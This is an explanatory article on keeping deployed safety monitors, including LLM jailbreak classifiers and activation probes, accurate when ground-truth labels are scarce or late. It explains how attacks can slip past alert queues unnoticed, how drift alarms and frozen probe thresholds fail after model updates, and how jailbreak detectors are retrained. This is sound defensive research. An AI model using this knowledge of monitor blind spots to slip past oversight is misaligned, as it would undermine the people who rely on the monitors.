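# Adapting deployed safety monitors when ground-truth labels are scarce or delayed

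## What monitors learn from labels, and what they miss without them

A safety monitor is a classifier, or several classifiers in layers, that watches a running system for harm. Banks run monitors on card payments, app stores run them on newly uploaded software, and AI companies run them on people's conversations with chatbots. The monitor gives each case a score, flags the cases that score above a threshold the operator picks, and clears the rest. The operator may block a flagged case, or send it to a human reviewer or a classifier that uses more compute.

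Developers train a monitor on cases with ground-truth labels. A ground-truth label is a verdict that the operator treats as correct, usually because a human reviewer gave it or because a later event, such as a disputed payment, established it. After release, most of the cases the monitor handles have no label, but the operator still has to judge whether the monitor works as well as it did and whether a retrained version would work better.

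### The threshold and its two errors

A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it clears, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Raising the threshold for flagging lowers the false-positive rate and raises the miss rate, so choosing a threshold means deciding how much weight to give each kind of error.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) monitor Google's Gemini model with probes, small classifiers that read its internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set the threshold by minimising a weighted average of errors, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The large weight on ordinary traffic makes sense because nearly all traffic is harmless, so even a tiny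 false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than there are attacks.

Precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, depends on how common harmful cases are. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful cases and flags 1% of harmless ones has a precision of 98.9% on a test set that is half harmful. Its precision falls to 47.6% in traffic where 1% of cases are harmful. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, therefore reports precision at assumed harm rates of 1%, 5% and 10% as well as on balanced test sets.

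An operator can also set a threshold without labels from live traffic by choosing a target flag rate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, did this for Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Their new system flags 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% for its predecessor, so false alarms make up at most 0.05% of traffic. The flag rate doesn't measure misses, and to find those they relied on human testers who tried to break the system.

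### Labels that are few, late or chosen by the monitor

The label rate is the share of decisions that ever receive a ground-truth label. Human review is expensive, so in most deployments the rate is low.

Label delay is the time between a decision and the arrival of its label. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts it at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, where the lender must wait for the loan to run its course. With a 90-day delay, the miss rate calculated today describes decisions made three months ago. Some labels never arrive. *STUDD* (2021), which proposes a way to detect drift without labels, notes that even when labels arrive, they often cover only some cases.

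Even with more and faster labels, selection would remain a problem, because reviewers spend their time on alerts, which require a decision. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at Pinterest that scores images and text for low-quality content. By default, reviewers see the items that score above a threshold. Items below it pass and are labeled mainly when an audit happens to select them. These are called selective labels because they exist only for cases that a person or system chose to examine. Here, the monitor's own threshold mostly determines which cases those are. Medical statisticians call the problem partial verification bias. As *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) explains, patients with a positive result on a quick test are more likely to get the definitive test, which biases estimates of the quick test's accuracy.

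Research on monitoring has mostly worked around these shortages. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 studies and found that coping with scarce labels came up as an explicit goal only 3.3% of the time. The usual substitute for missing labels is watching for drift.

### Drift, and a limit on every unlabelled test

Let x be everything the monitor receives about a case, and y the correct verdict. Input drift is a change in P(x), the distribution of cases that arrive, while P(y|x), the distribution of correct verdicts for a given x, stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), so cases with the same x now deserve a different verdict. Papers use these names inconsistently. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) uses "concept drift" for any change in the distribution, and notes that input drift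 is also called "virtual" or "data" drift and that a change in P(y|x) is also called "real" drift.

Input drift alone can badly degrade a monitor. When Kramár and colleagues tested a simple linear probe trained on short prompts, it missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts and 99.13% in very long ones, even though the definition of an attack was the same for both. Concept drift often starts with a change the operator makes. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a factory that tightens its tolerance for defects, so that a part that passed inspection last month now fails, although it looks exactly the same.

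A drift signal is a statistic that an operator computes without labels, from inputs, scores or internal activations, to try to detect drift. No such signal can detect pure concept drift, in which P(x) does not change.

Two worlds can produce the same conversations with the same frequencies, yet differ in whether one group of conversations, G, is harmless (world A) or harmful (world B). An operator collects n conversations without labels and runs a test that should raise an alarm only in world B. Because the distribution of conversations, P(x), is the same in both worlds, any given set of n conversations is equally probable in each. The test may also use the monitor's scores and activations, but the monitor computes both from the conversations. Any such test therefore raises an alarm with the same probability, a, in both worlds, so its rate of correct alarms equals its rate of false alarms.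 If the two worlds are equally likely beforehand, the test is wrong with probability ½·a + ½·(1 − a) = ½, the same as a coin toss.

Lamaakal and colleagues state this as a proposition. The result does not depend on the sample size n, so a million more unlabelled conversations would not help. A single correct label from G would distinguish the two worlds, as would a memo announcing that the policy had changed. Lamaakal and colleagues' method therefore uses the revised definition and a few examples labelled under it.

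Experiments agree with the proof. In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink (2026) pooled a model's estimates of its own error into one statistic that needs no labels and tested it on artificially corrupted images. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.955 at detecting input drift and exactly 0.500 when only the labels changed. Solozobov tracked four label-free measures over 1.37 million loans, and altering only the labels left all four exactly the same. These label-only results were guaranteed because the numbers going into the computation didn't change, so they illustrate the proof but add no independent evidence for it.

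How much this matters in practice depends on how often concept drift is pure. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) also defines mixed drift, in which P(x) and P(y|x) change together, and an unlabelled test can detect it. Many real changes are probably mixed, since a new attack tends to come with new wording. But the alarm then responds to the new wording and doesn't show the operator how many verdicts have changed. In *MLDemon*, Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022) make the more general point that a change in the inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of accuracy. They also prove that a policy of requesting labels only after a drift alarm has no useful worst-case guarantee, whatever detector raises the alarm. Their own policy keeps requesting some labels on a schedule, but requests fewer when the drift signal has proved reliable. In their tests it needed up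 to 40% fewer labels than a fixed schedule, although they assume that experts provide labels without delay.

Some methods go further and estimate accuracy without new labels. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a technique that takes old labelled cases, gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common, and recomputes the monitor's performance. This is sound if P(y|x) has stayed the same, but the method cannot check whether it has. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) built an estimator from a model's confidence scores that was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones across several benchmarks. They also proved that, without further assumptions, accuracy on new data is identifiable only if the old labelled data and the new inputs together determine P(y|x). These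 estimates can be good, but an operator who uses one is relying on an assumption about the drift.

### An attack that the alert queue does not show

Suppose a chatbot handles 100,000 conversations in a week, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its safety monitor catches 900 of the harmful ones and also flags 990 harmless conversations. The next week is identical except that a new attack adds 500 harmful conversations, and the monitor misses all of them.

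| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 | 100,500 |
| Harmful | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Harmful and flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Harmful and cleared | 100 | 600 |
| Harmless and flagged | 990 | 990 |
| Precision | 900 / 1,890 = 47.6% | 900 / 1,890 = 47.6% |
| Miss rate | 100 / 1,000 = 10% | 600 / 1,500 = 40% |

Reviewers who label every alert and nothing else see the same queue in both weeks, with a precision of 47.6% each time. Their labels are correct and on time, but they don't show that the miss rate has quadrupled. Hiring more reviewers for the alert queue would not help, because all 600 misses lie outside it.

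A drift signal might help here, depending on what the attack looks like. The new conversations make up half a percent of traffic. If they contain strange encodings, a test on the inputs could detect them. If they imitate ordinary coding questions well enough, the monitor receives cases that look the same as before but more often deserve the opposite verdict. For the monitor, this is concept drift, and the proof above applies to the extent that the mix of inputs has not changed.

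*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) finds the same asymmetry in simulations of algorithms that search health records for patients with a given condition. Reviewers check every patient the algorithm flags and a sample of the others, so precision has no sampling error. Treating the reviewed patients as representative distorts the other accuracy figures, some of them badly.

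### Weighting each label by its chance of existing

The remedy is a random audit, in which the operator samples cases with known probabilities, including some the monitor cleared. Estimates from those labels need to account for the sampling probabilities. Suppose reviewers label all 1,890 alerts and one in a hundred of the cleared conversations. After the attack, the audit covers about 986 conversations and finds, on average, six of the 600 misses. If the operator pools the labels without adjusting for the different sampling rates, six of the 906 harmful cases are misses, which gives a miss rate of 0.7% when the true rate is 40%.

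Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by letting each labelled case count as one over its chance of being labelled. If case i had a chance qᵢ of getting a label, the estimate is

**estimated miss rate = (sum of 1/qᵢ over labelled harmful cases that the monitor cleared) ÷ (sum of 1/qᵢ over all labelled harmful cases)**

If a case has probability q of being labelled, it counts 1/q times when it is labelled, so on average it counts once. In the example, every alert is labelled and counts once, while each conversation in the audit had a 0.01 probability of being labelled and counts 100 times. Six audited misses therefore count as 600, and the estimated miss rate is 600 / (600 + 900) = 40%. Before the attack, the audit would find one miss on average, giving 100 / (100 + 900) = 10%.

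Those are averages, and a single week's audit can differ widely from them. Finding two misses instead of one in the quiet week would raise the estimate from 10% to 18%, so the number of labels needed to notice the new attack has to be calculated separately. Gao and colleagues use this formula for Pinterest's monitor and cap extreme weights so that a few rare finds cannot dominate the estimate. The cap makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias.

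The sample can favor some cases over others if the results are weighted to correct for it. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, deliberately over-samples the reports on which the model was least certain, then uses weighting to estimate rates for the whole population. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) extends the weighting to any performance measure that scores one case at a time. It also notes that the weights depend on each case's chance of being labeled, which is known exactly in a simulation but usually has to be estimated elsewhere. An operator who runs a random audit sets these chances and can record them. Labels from user complaints come with no such record, and people may well complain more about some harms than others.

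Weighting cannot correct for cases that have no chance of review. Suppose the auditors skip 5,000 cleared conversations in a language that none of them reads, and all 500 new attacks are in that language. For those conversations q is zero, so the weight 1/q is undefined. The labels from the other conversations contain one miss on average, which gives an estimated miss rate of 10%. A larger audit under the same rule would only narrow the uncertainty around the same wrong estimate. If the 100 older misses all lie outside the skipped group, the operator can conclude only that the miss rate is between 10% (if the skipped conversations are all harmless) and 5,100 / 6,000 = 85% (if they are all harmful).

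Statisticians call the missing condition positivity. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, warn that when it fails, the data may not determine the treatment effects that researchers usually estimate. *Positivity* (2022) separates groups that are empty by rule from groups that are empty by chance, and shows that the same table of data can be consistent with either. A larger sample can fill only the groups that are empty by chance. An operator who finds no labels for some type of conversation therefore needs the audit's rules to tell whether they are missing by rule or by chance. Pinterest's system helps with this by storing the audit probability next to each label.

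### Measuring a monitor and retraining it

Operators need labels both to measure the current monitor and to train the next one, but the same sample rarely suits both purposes. Measurement requires every case to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. A plain random sample meets that requirement but is poor training material when harm is rare, because 1,000 random conversations from the quiet week would contain only about ten harmful ones. Cases near the threshold, or many variants of the new attack, are more useful for retraining. Operators can find such cases through active labelling, which means choosing cases by how useful their labels should be. Once an audit has found a few examples of the attack, a reviewer can also search the logs for similar ones. These are good training data, but they can't be used in the miss-rate formula because nobody knows what chance each had of being found.

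A monitor's own known mistakes can be a very bad sample to retrain it on. Gao and colleagues retrained Pinterest's model on different selections of stored cases and measured the miss rate on the following month, with the lowest-scoring half of items cleared. The miss rate was 15.56% after retraining on a random selection, 16.00% after retraining on uncertain cases, and 71.92% after retraining on the model's errors. They suspect that the model trained on errors overfitted to distorted labels. The chatbot example suggests how that could happen. Its log of known errors would contain 990 false alarms and about six misses, so nearly every correction would push the monitor towards flagging less.

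Gao and colleagues got their best results by retraining on a mixture of representative, uncertain and recent cases. The system accepted a mixture only if its share of positives and its spread of scores were close to those of live traffic. Over six monthly rounds, the average miss rate was 13.29%, compared with 17.73% for random selection and 21.69% for no retraining. The comparison is an offline replay of one content signal at one company, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere. It also depended on the audits a second time, because Gao and colleagues used the weighted audit labels to calculate the miss rates that distinguished the good recipe from the disastrous one.

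## Drift alarms on language-model safety classifiers

Operators of language-model safety classifiers often have no fresh labels like those from Pinterest's audits. The classifiers' scores cost almost nothing and are available immediately, so an operator can monitor them and raise an alarm when their distribution changes. No alarm of this kind can detect pure concept drift, but many can detect other changes. It is hard to know how to respond to an alarm, because even a classifier that works perfectly will produce different scores when the prompts change.

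### Testing scores and embeddings for change

A standard test for a change in scores is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, runs it on a sliding window:

1. Take the first w scores (100 or 200) and freeze them as the reference.
2. Keep the latest w scores in a window that moves forward one prompt at a time.
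3. For every score s, work out the share of the window at or below s and the share of the reference at or below s. The statistic D is the largest gap between these two shares at any s.
4. Raise an alarm if D exceeds a threshold.

A test repeated after every prompt has many chances to raise a false alarm, and the threshold has to account for this. Leong ran the test on 50 streams of harmless prompts with no shift, recorded the largest D in each stream, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those maxima. This controls false alarms over a stream of that length, but a longer stream would have more chances to exceed the threshold.

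If a new kind of prompt makes up a fraction m of the window and the rest is as before, D cannot exceed m, apart from sampling noise, because it equals m times the largest gap between the new and old prompts' score distributions. In one of Leong's follow-up tests the threshold was 0.292, so new prompts had to fill roughly 29% of the window before an alarm became likely, however unusual their scores. Increasing the reference from 100 to 500 frozen scores lowered the threshold to 0.187, and the test then caught a shift in 30% of the traffic in all ten streams, up from four. But the attack in the earlier chatbot example made up half a percent of conversations, so it could move D by at most 0.005.

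The maximum mean discrepancy test works on embeddings, the lists of several hundred or several thousand numbers that represent a prompt inside the classifier. It first turns the distance between two embeddings a and b into a similarity, exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 when they are identical and close to 0 when they are far apart. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The statistic is

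**MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the reference − 2 × average similarity between the two**

If the window and the reference come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the statistic is near zero. If the new prompts occupy a different region, the last average falls and the statistic rises. Leong shuffled reference embeddings into random groups 1,000 times to find out how large the statistic gets by chance. Unlike the score test, this test can detect a new kind of prompt that receives the same scores as the old kind.

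### What 800 simulated streams measured

Leong tried the score test on four classifiers: two fine-tuned versions of the small text encoder DeBERTa and two much larger language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted collections: reworded harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish, harmful passages inside long harmless texts, jailbreaks from public databases, and harmful prompts with machine-generated suffixes. Leong ran each classifier on each collection with 20 random seeds and two window sizes, for a total of 800 runs.

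In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), the test succeeded, meaning it raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a paired stream with no shift. It raised a false alarm in the other 106 runs and never missed a shift. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came 39.7 prompts after the shift on average. Some delay is unavoidable because shifted prompts first have to fill enough of the window. The delay also varied with the classifier and the type of shift in ways that would be hard to predict. Llama Guard's alarm took 93.9 prompts for Singlish and 27.9 for suffixes, while the main DeBERTa classifier's took 32.2 and 36.5. In a smaller trial, the embedding test detected all 120 shifts as soon as its window was full, with false alarms on between 0% and 10% of unshifted windows.

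These detection rates are good, but Leong stresses that they measure "detection of a constructed change in score distribution, not of accuracy degradation". The reference prompts were harmless and the shifted ones mostly harmful, so a classifier that judged every prompt correctly would score the two groups very differently and set off the alarm at once. The alarm would not go off if the classifier missed the new harmful prompts and gave them the same low scores as the harmless ones.

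An accident in the set-up supports the same point. The code cut every text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless padding in 200 of the 300 long texts. The test raised alarms on those streams too, in response to the padding.

Ordinary traffic can cause false alarms in the same way. Leong ran the DeBERTa test on a mixture of harmless prompts from five sources, including chat, code and creative writing, using the threshold from the simpler traffic. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. Recalibrating the threshold on the mixture brought the rate down to 2.6%. That fix works as long as the mixture stays the same, but a product change that brought in more creative writing would presumably raise the rate again.

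Slow or rare attacks are even harder to detect. In a simulation, the score test needed 20% of the stream to be shifted to detect the change four times out of five. CUSUM, a test that adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate with 4% of the stream shifted, after about 930 prompts. On mixed traffic, however, CUSUM raised false alarms on nearly every stream in one run and on 6.6% of streams in another run of nominally the same experiment, and Leong could not tell which result was correct.

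### An automatic correction that had no effect

After an alarm, Leong's system tries to correct a threshold without waiting for labels, using weighted conformal prediction. The unweighted version computes, for each old labeled case, 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct verdict. It then finds the value q that about 90% of these numbers do not exceed. For a new prompt, it keeps each verdict, "harmful" or "harmless", for which 1 minus the classifier's probability is at most q. If exactly one verdict remains, the system uses it. Otherwise it abstains, and a person can decide. As long as new cases resemble the old ones, the method's coverage, meaning the share of cases in which it keeps the correct verdict, is at least 90%.

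Coverage can fall sharply when the prompts shift. For Llama Guard, it fell from 89% to about 54% on the public jailbreaks. The weighted version recomputes q, giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new traffic. The correct weight for a case x is P(x) in the new traffic divided by P(x) in the old. To estimate this ratio, Leong trained a logistic regression to distinguish old embeddings from new ones, used the predicted odds that a case was new as its weight, and clipped the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

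There were only a few hundred embeddings, each with between 768 and 4,096 numbers, so a regression can nearly always find some combination of those numbers that separates the two groups perfectly. It then treats every old case as certainly old, and all the weights drop to the floor of 0.1, which has the same effect as not weighting at all. This happened for three of the four classifiers, on each of the three shifts in the trial. In one control, Leong split a single set of unshifted embeddings at random. The regression still told the halves apart with 94% accuracy on the cases it had trained on, but did no better than chance on others.

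This problem is not visible in the output. A common check on such weights is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where a low value means that a few cases dominate. With 300 weights of 0.1, it is 30² / 3 = 300, the highest possible value. The threshold also moves slightly, because the formula adds a fixed weight of 1 for the new prompt. The total weight is then 31, so q has to cover 90% of that, or 27.9, which takes 279 of the 300 old cases (93%), compared with about 90% in the unweighted version. An operator who saw an alarm followed by a changed threshold could reasonably conclude that the correction had worked.

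Perfect separation became impossible when each embedding was compressed to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On the public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 numbers, the weights for ShieldGemma collapsed again, and with 128, the weights for both classifiers collapsed.

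The evidence for this recovery is limited because Leong measured it on only one shift. The method assumes input drift, but all the old cases in the trial were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so it isn't clear how well the method would handle the drift it was designed for. Leong also did not count abstentions, which matters because a q loose enough to keep both verdicts for every prompt would give 100% coverage without classifying any of them.

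### High confidence from a classifier that is guessing

The opposite error is to miss a large loss of accuracy because the signals change little. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression to detect toxic comments from the embeddings of Qwen language models. They then froze the classifier and perturbed the embeddings of the test comments to imitate an update of the language model. ROC-AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one, fell from 85% to 50%, the level of chance. Mean confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8.

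Confidence measures how far a comment lies from the classifier's boundary, on either side. Noise moves many comments across the boundary without leaving them any closer to it, so an operator who watched average confidence would have seen it dip modestly but remain high.

Sahoo and colleagues describe a perturbation of magnitude 0.02 as a turn of about one degree, but their formula turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. The formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, so the noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60, while the embedding has length 1. Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so the angle between the original and perturbed embeddings is about arctan(0.60), or 31 degrees.

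Real model updates can rotate activations substantially without much effect on a probe's performance. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to reasoning models distilled from those bases. The cosine between a prompt's activations in the base and distilled models was between 0.79 and 0.96, or angles of 16 to 38 degrees. Yet the probes' AUC on the main test set changed by no more than 0.011.

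Sahoo and colleagues draw fresh noise for every comment, which destroys information. A model update instead changes the activations of all prompts through the same new model, so similar prompts tend to move together, and a boundary that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones often still does. Sahoo and colleagues also report a collapse when they add one fixed vector to every embedding. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, because a fixed vector changes every score by nearly the same amount and should leave the ranking almost intact. They say they do not know how large the drift from production updates is. Their experiment is good evidence that a classifier can stay confident after losing accuracy, but weak evidence that ordinary updates cause such a loss.

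### Real model updates and a frozen threshold

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how real updates to two open models affected frozen probes. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the probes' median AUC by at most 0.006. Fine-tuning with small add-on weights lowered it by 0.037 to 0.057, and in 13.75% of those cases left the AUC below 0.70. Some probes were much more fragile than others, with AUC falling by 0.05 or more in 57% of tests of probes for personal information but only 8% of tests of probes that predict refusals.

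A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a probe's threshold still works after a model update. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a public successor. When an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC changed by only 0.0058. In another Mistral update, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, with the AUC almost unchanged at 0.97 to 0.98. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, but the scores had shifted relative to the fixed threshold.

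Across 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. All 18 would have passed Duan's criteria, which use only AUC. Most of the large changes came from replacing base models with instruction-tuned ones. The threshold failed in three of nine updates to later versions or training stages, which probably resemble a routine release more closely. Shire and Kim warn, however, that the two sets of tests also differed in other ways.

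A label-free alarm suits this sort of failure because the operator can run the same stored harmless prompts through the old model and the new one, so any change in the scores comes from the model. Shire and Kim tried two alarms on 156 combinations of probe and model layer. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged 96.6% of the damaged combinations, but also 45.7% of the undamaged ones, because it responds to changes anywhere in the score distribution. Their own check looks only at the share of scores above the threshold. It estimates that share before and after the update, using a normal curve with the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores, and raises an alarm if the share has doubled or halved. It flagged 91.8% of the damaged combinations and 10.2% of the undamaged ones.

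### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some operators will want an estimate of accuracy and not just an alarm. Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues developed in 2022, provides one. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 old labelled cases wrong. The operator finds the confidence level t that exactly 100 of the 1,000 cases fall below. If 180 of 1,000 new cases then fall below t, the estimated error rate is 18%. The estimate relies on the number of cases below t matching the number of errors, but those 180 cases need not be the ones the classifier got wrong.

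This works only if the same t is still right after the drift, so confidence must fall about as fast as accuracy. In the experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, confidence did not fall that fast, and predictions made with 90% confidence after the perturbation were correct only 56% of the time. On the real updates that Shire and Kim collected, an alarm based on this estimator rarely went off without cause but caught only 47.9% of the damaged combinations.

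Garg and colleagues proved that no such estimate is right under every kind of drift, and a small example shows why. Out of 1,000 cases, a monitor flags 50 harmful and 50 harmless ones and misses 10 harmful ones. The next week it flags 150 out of 1,000, and two kinds of drift could produce that same count. The first is input drift that makes suspicious-looking cases more common. Precision is then still 50%, and the monitor has missed about 9 harmful cases. The second is label shift, in which harm becomes more common but harmful and harmless cases each look the way they did before. The monitor then still catches five out of six harmful cases, so about 124 cases must be harmful to produce 150 flags. That gives a precision of 69% and 21 misses.

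### Watching harm subgroups instead of all traffic

Drift tests on all traffic react to poetry as readily as to attacks, so it makes sense to monitor the areas where errors do the most damage. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) do this for toxic comments in *DriftGuard*, using five kinds of signal. They tested the signals on two shifts. In the first, a classifier trained on older news-site comments from the Civil Comments collection was run on newer ones. In the second, a classifier trained on ordinary toxic comments was run on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers.

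| Signal | What it needs | Newer news comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in wording across all comments | Text | No alarm | No alarm |
| Change in the classifier's uncertainty | Scores | No alarm | Alarm |
| Change in predicted toxicity | Scores | No alarm | Alarm |
| Change in attacks on identity groups | Annotations of each comment | Alarm | Not available |
| Change in the share of missed toxic comments | Ground-truth labels | Alarm | Alarm |

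On the newer news comments, missed toxic comments rose by 1.2 percentage points as a share of all comments, but only the signals that needed annotations or labels went off. Those an operator could have computed from text and scores alone stayed below their thresholds. Xin and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence for monitoring harm directly, but it is also evidence for having labels. They suggest that a live system could use delayed reviews or proxy labels, such as disagreement between models, but they don't test this. The score-based signals did work on DynaHate, which was a much larger change. The wording signal reached 0.28 against a hand-picked threshold of 0.30, so we can conclude little from its failure to go off.

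In this system, an alarm triggers retraining on 800 recent comments. Of these, 85% are chosen using labels, mainly toxic comments with low scores and harmless ones with high scores. The rest are the comments the classifier is least certain about. On DynaHate, the miss rate fell from 28.9% to 14.8%.

It is hard to know how much of that came from retraining, because Xin and colleagues also chose a new flagging threshold for the retrained classifier. They set it using labelled DynaHate comments, aiming for a miss rate of 15%, while the old classifier kept the threshold from its old data. The retrained classifier's miss rate was almost exactly 15%, but macro F1, which averages performance on toxic and harmless comments, rose only from 0.533 to 0.534. Xin and colleagues do not report results for the old classifier with a new threshold, which would have been the natural comparison.

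They do compare the recipe with retraining on 800 random comments, half of them toxic, which gave a higher miss rate of 18.3%. But the random sample did slightly better than the recipe by another measure, missed toxic comments as a share of all comments. On a single test set, both measures must rank the two methods in the same order, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

### What each alarm justifies

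An alarm from a test on live scores or embeddings tells the operator that the traffic looks different, but not whether the monitor is making more errors. This justifies labeling some recent cases, including ones the monitor cleared, but not moving the threshold. A rise in high scores might come from an attack, and raising the threshold would then let more of it through. The rise might also come from a wave of horror fiction, and keeping the old threshold would then waste reviewers' time. Leong recommends using such alarms to prompt triage, not to trigger automatic enforcement.

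If an alarm fires on stored harmless prompts after a model update, the operator can be justified in setting a new threshold immediately. Shire and Kim recomputed the threshold so that the updated model's probe flagged 1% of those prompts. In nine comparisons, this brought the average false-positive rate on other harmless prompts to within 2% of its target. The operator must already know that the prompts used to set the threshold are harmless. When Shire and Kim set it from live traffic instead, and the harmful share of that traffic rose from 1% to 5%, the threshold also rose and the probe caught only 20% to 32% of harmful prompts. The operator should also run stored harmful prompts through the new model, because the false-positive rate doesn't measure how many harmful prompts the probe misses.

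Before retraining, the operator needs evidence that the monitor has become worse at telling harmful cases from harmless ones, and this requires labels. After a model update, old labels may be enough, because the correct verdicts on stored prompts haven't changed. If the AUC on those prompts has dropped, the operator can retrain the probe on the new model's activations for the same prompts.

Duan found a repair that needs no labels. It runs a set of prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and keeps the old probe. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this either recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought AUC back above 0.70. However, it does not correct the threshold. Shire and Kim found that, with one common way of fitting the map, the false-positive rate was still off its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case they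 tried.

If the traffic has changed but the model has not, the operator cannot use old labels to measure how well the monitor classifies the new cases. The operator has to wait for new labels or retrain the monitor on its own predictions.

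## A jailbreak detector retrained on its own predictions

An operator who can't wait for new labels can try self-training, which means retraining a monitor on its own predictions as if they were ground-truth labels. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) found that a jailbreak detector updated this way for nine months did as well as one retrained every week on true labels. They conclude that, in this setting, the updates need no human labels after the first month.

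### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations. They took about 900 of the jailbreaks from online forums and checked these by hand. They simulated the other 3,000 using 76 jailbreak templates from a website where users voted for the ones that worked. They drew ten templates per day, favouring those that had many votes or were gaining them quickly, and put a different harmful request into each copy.

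The detector is a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned on human labels for the first month's prompts. Without retraining, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. To test self-training, Piet and colleagues used the current detector each week to label all of that week's prompts. They added these labels to the training set, which still contained the first month's human labels, and trained a new detector on the whole set. For comparison, they also retrained the detector every week on the true label of every prompt.

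The table shows the share of jailbreaks that each version caught.

| Set-up | False-positive rate | No retraining | Self-labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly updates | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Same | 1% | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly updates | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Same | 1% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, monthly updates | 1% | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
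| One week of initial labels, updates every two months | 1% | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| One month of initial labels, weekly updates to the final layer only | 1% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

The result in the first row is strong. Piet and colleagues repeated that comparison with ten random seeds, and the uncertainty was ±2 points for the fixed detector and less than ±0.1 for the other two. They ran the set-ups in the last five rows only once each, so the half-point gap between self-training and no retraining in the fourth row, where self-training did worse, could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for self-training's 2.3-point shortfall against true labels.

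### Why a detector can learn from its own labels

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, explain that the new information comes from the positions of the unlabelled points. Harmful and harmless prompts might form two clouds of points, with the classifier's boundary midway between them. A week later, both clouds have moved a little. If no point has moved further than the margin, the distance from a cloud to the boundary, the old boundary still labels every point correctly. But it is no longer in the middle of the gap, and another week of movement might carry some points across it. Retraining on the new points moves the boundary back to the middle, and the old classifier only has to tell the two clouds apart.

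Self-training works only if training favours a wide margin. Developers encourage this through regularisation, a penalty or restriction that keeps a model simple. Otherwise, the old boundary already fits all the labels it produced, so retraining need not move it. In a test on handwritten digits gradually rotated by up to 60 degrees, removing regularisation cut the accuracy of self-training from 83.8% to 45.8%.

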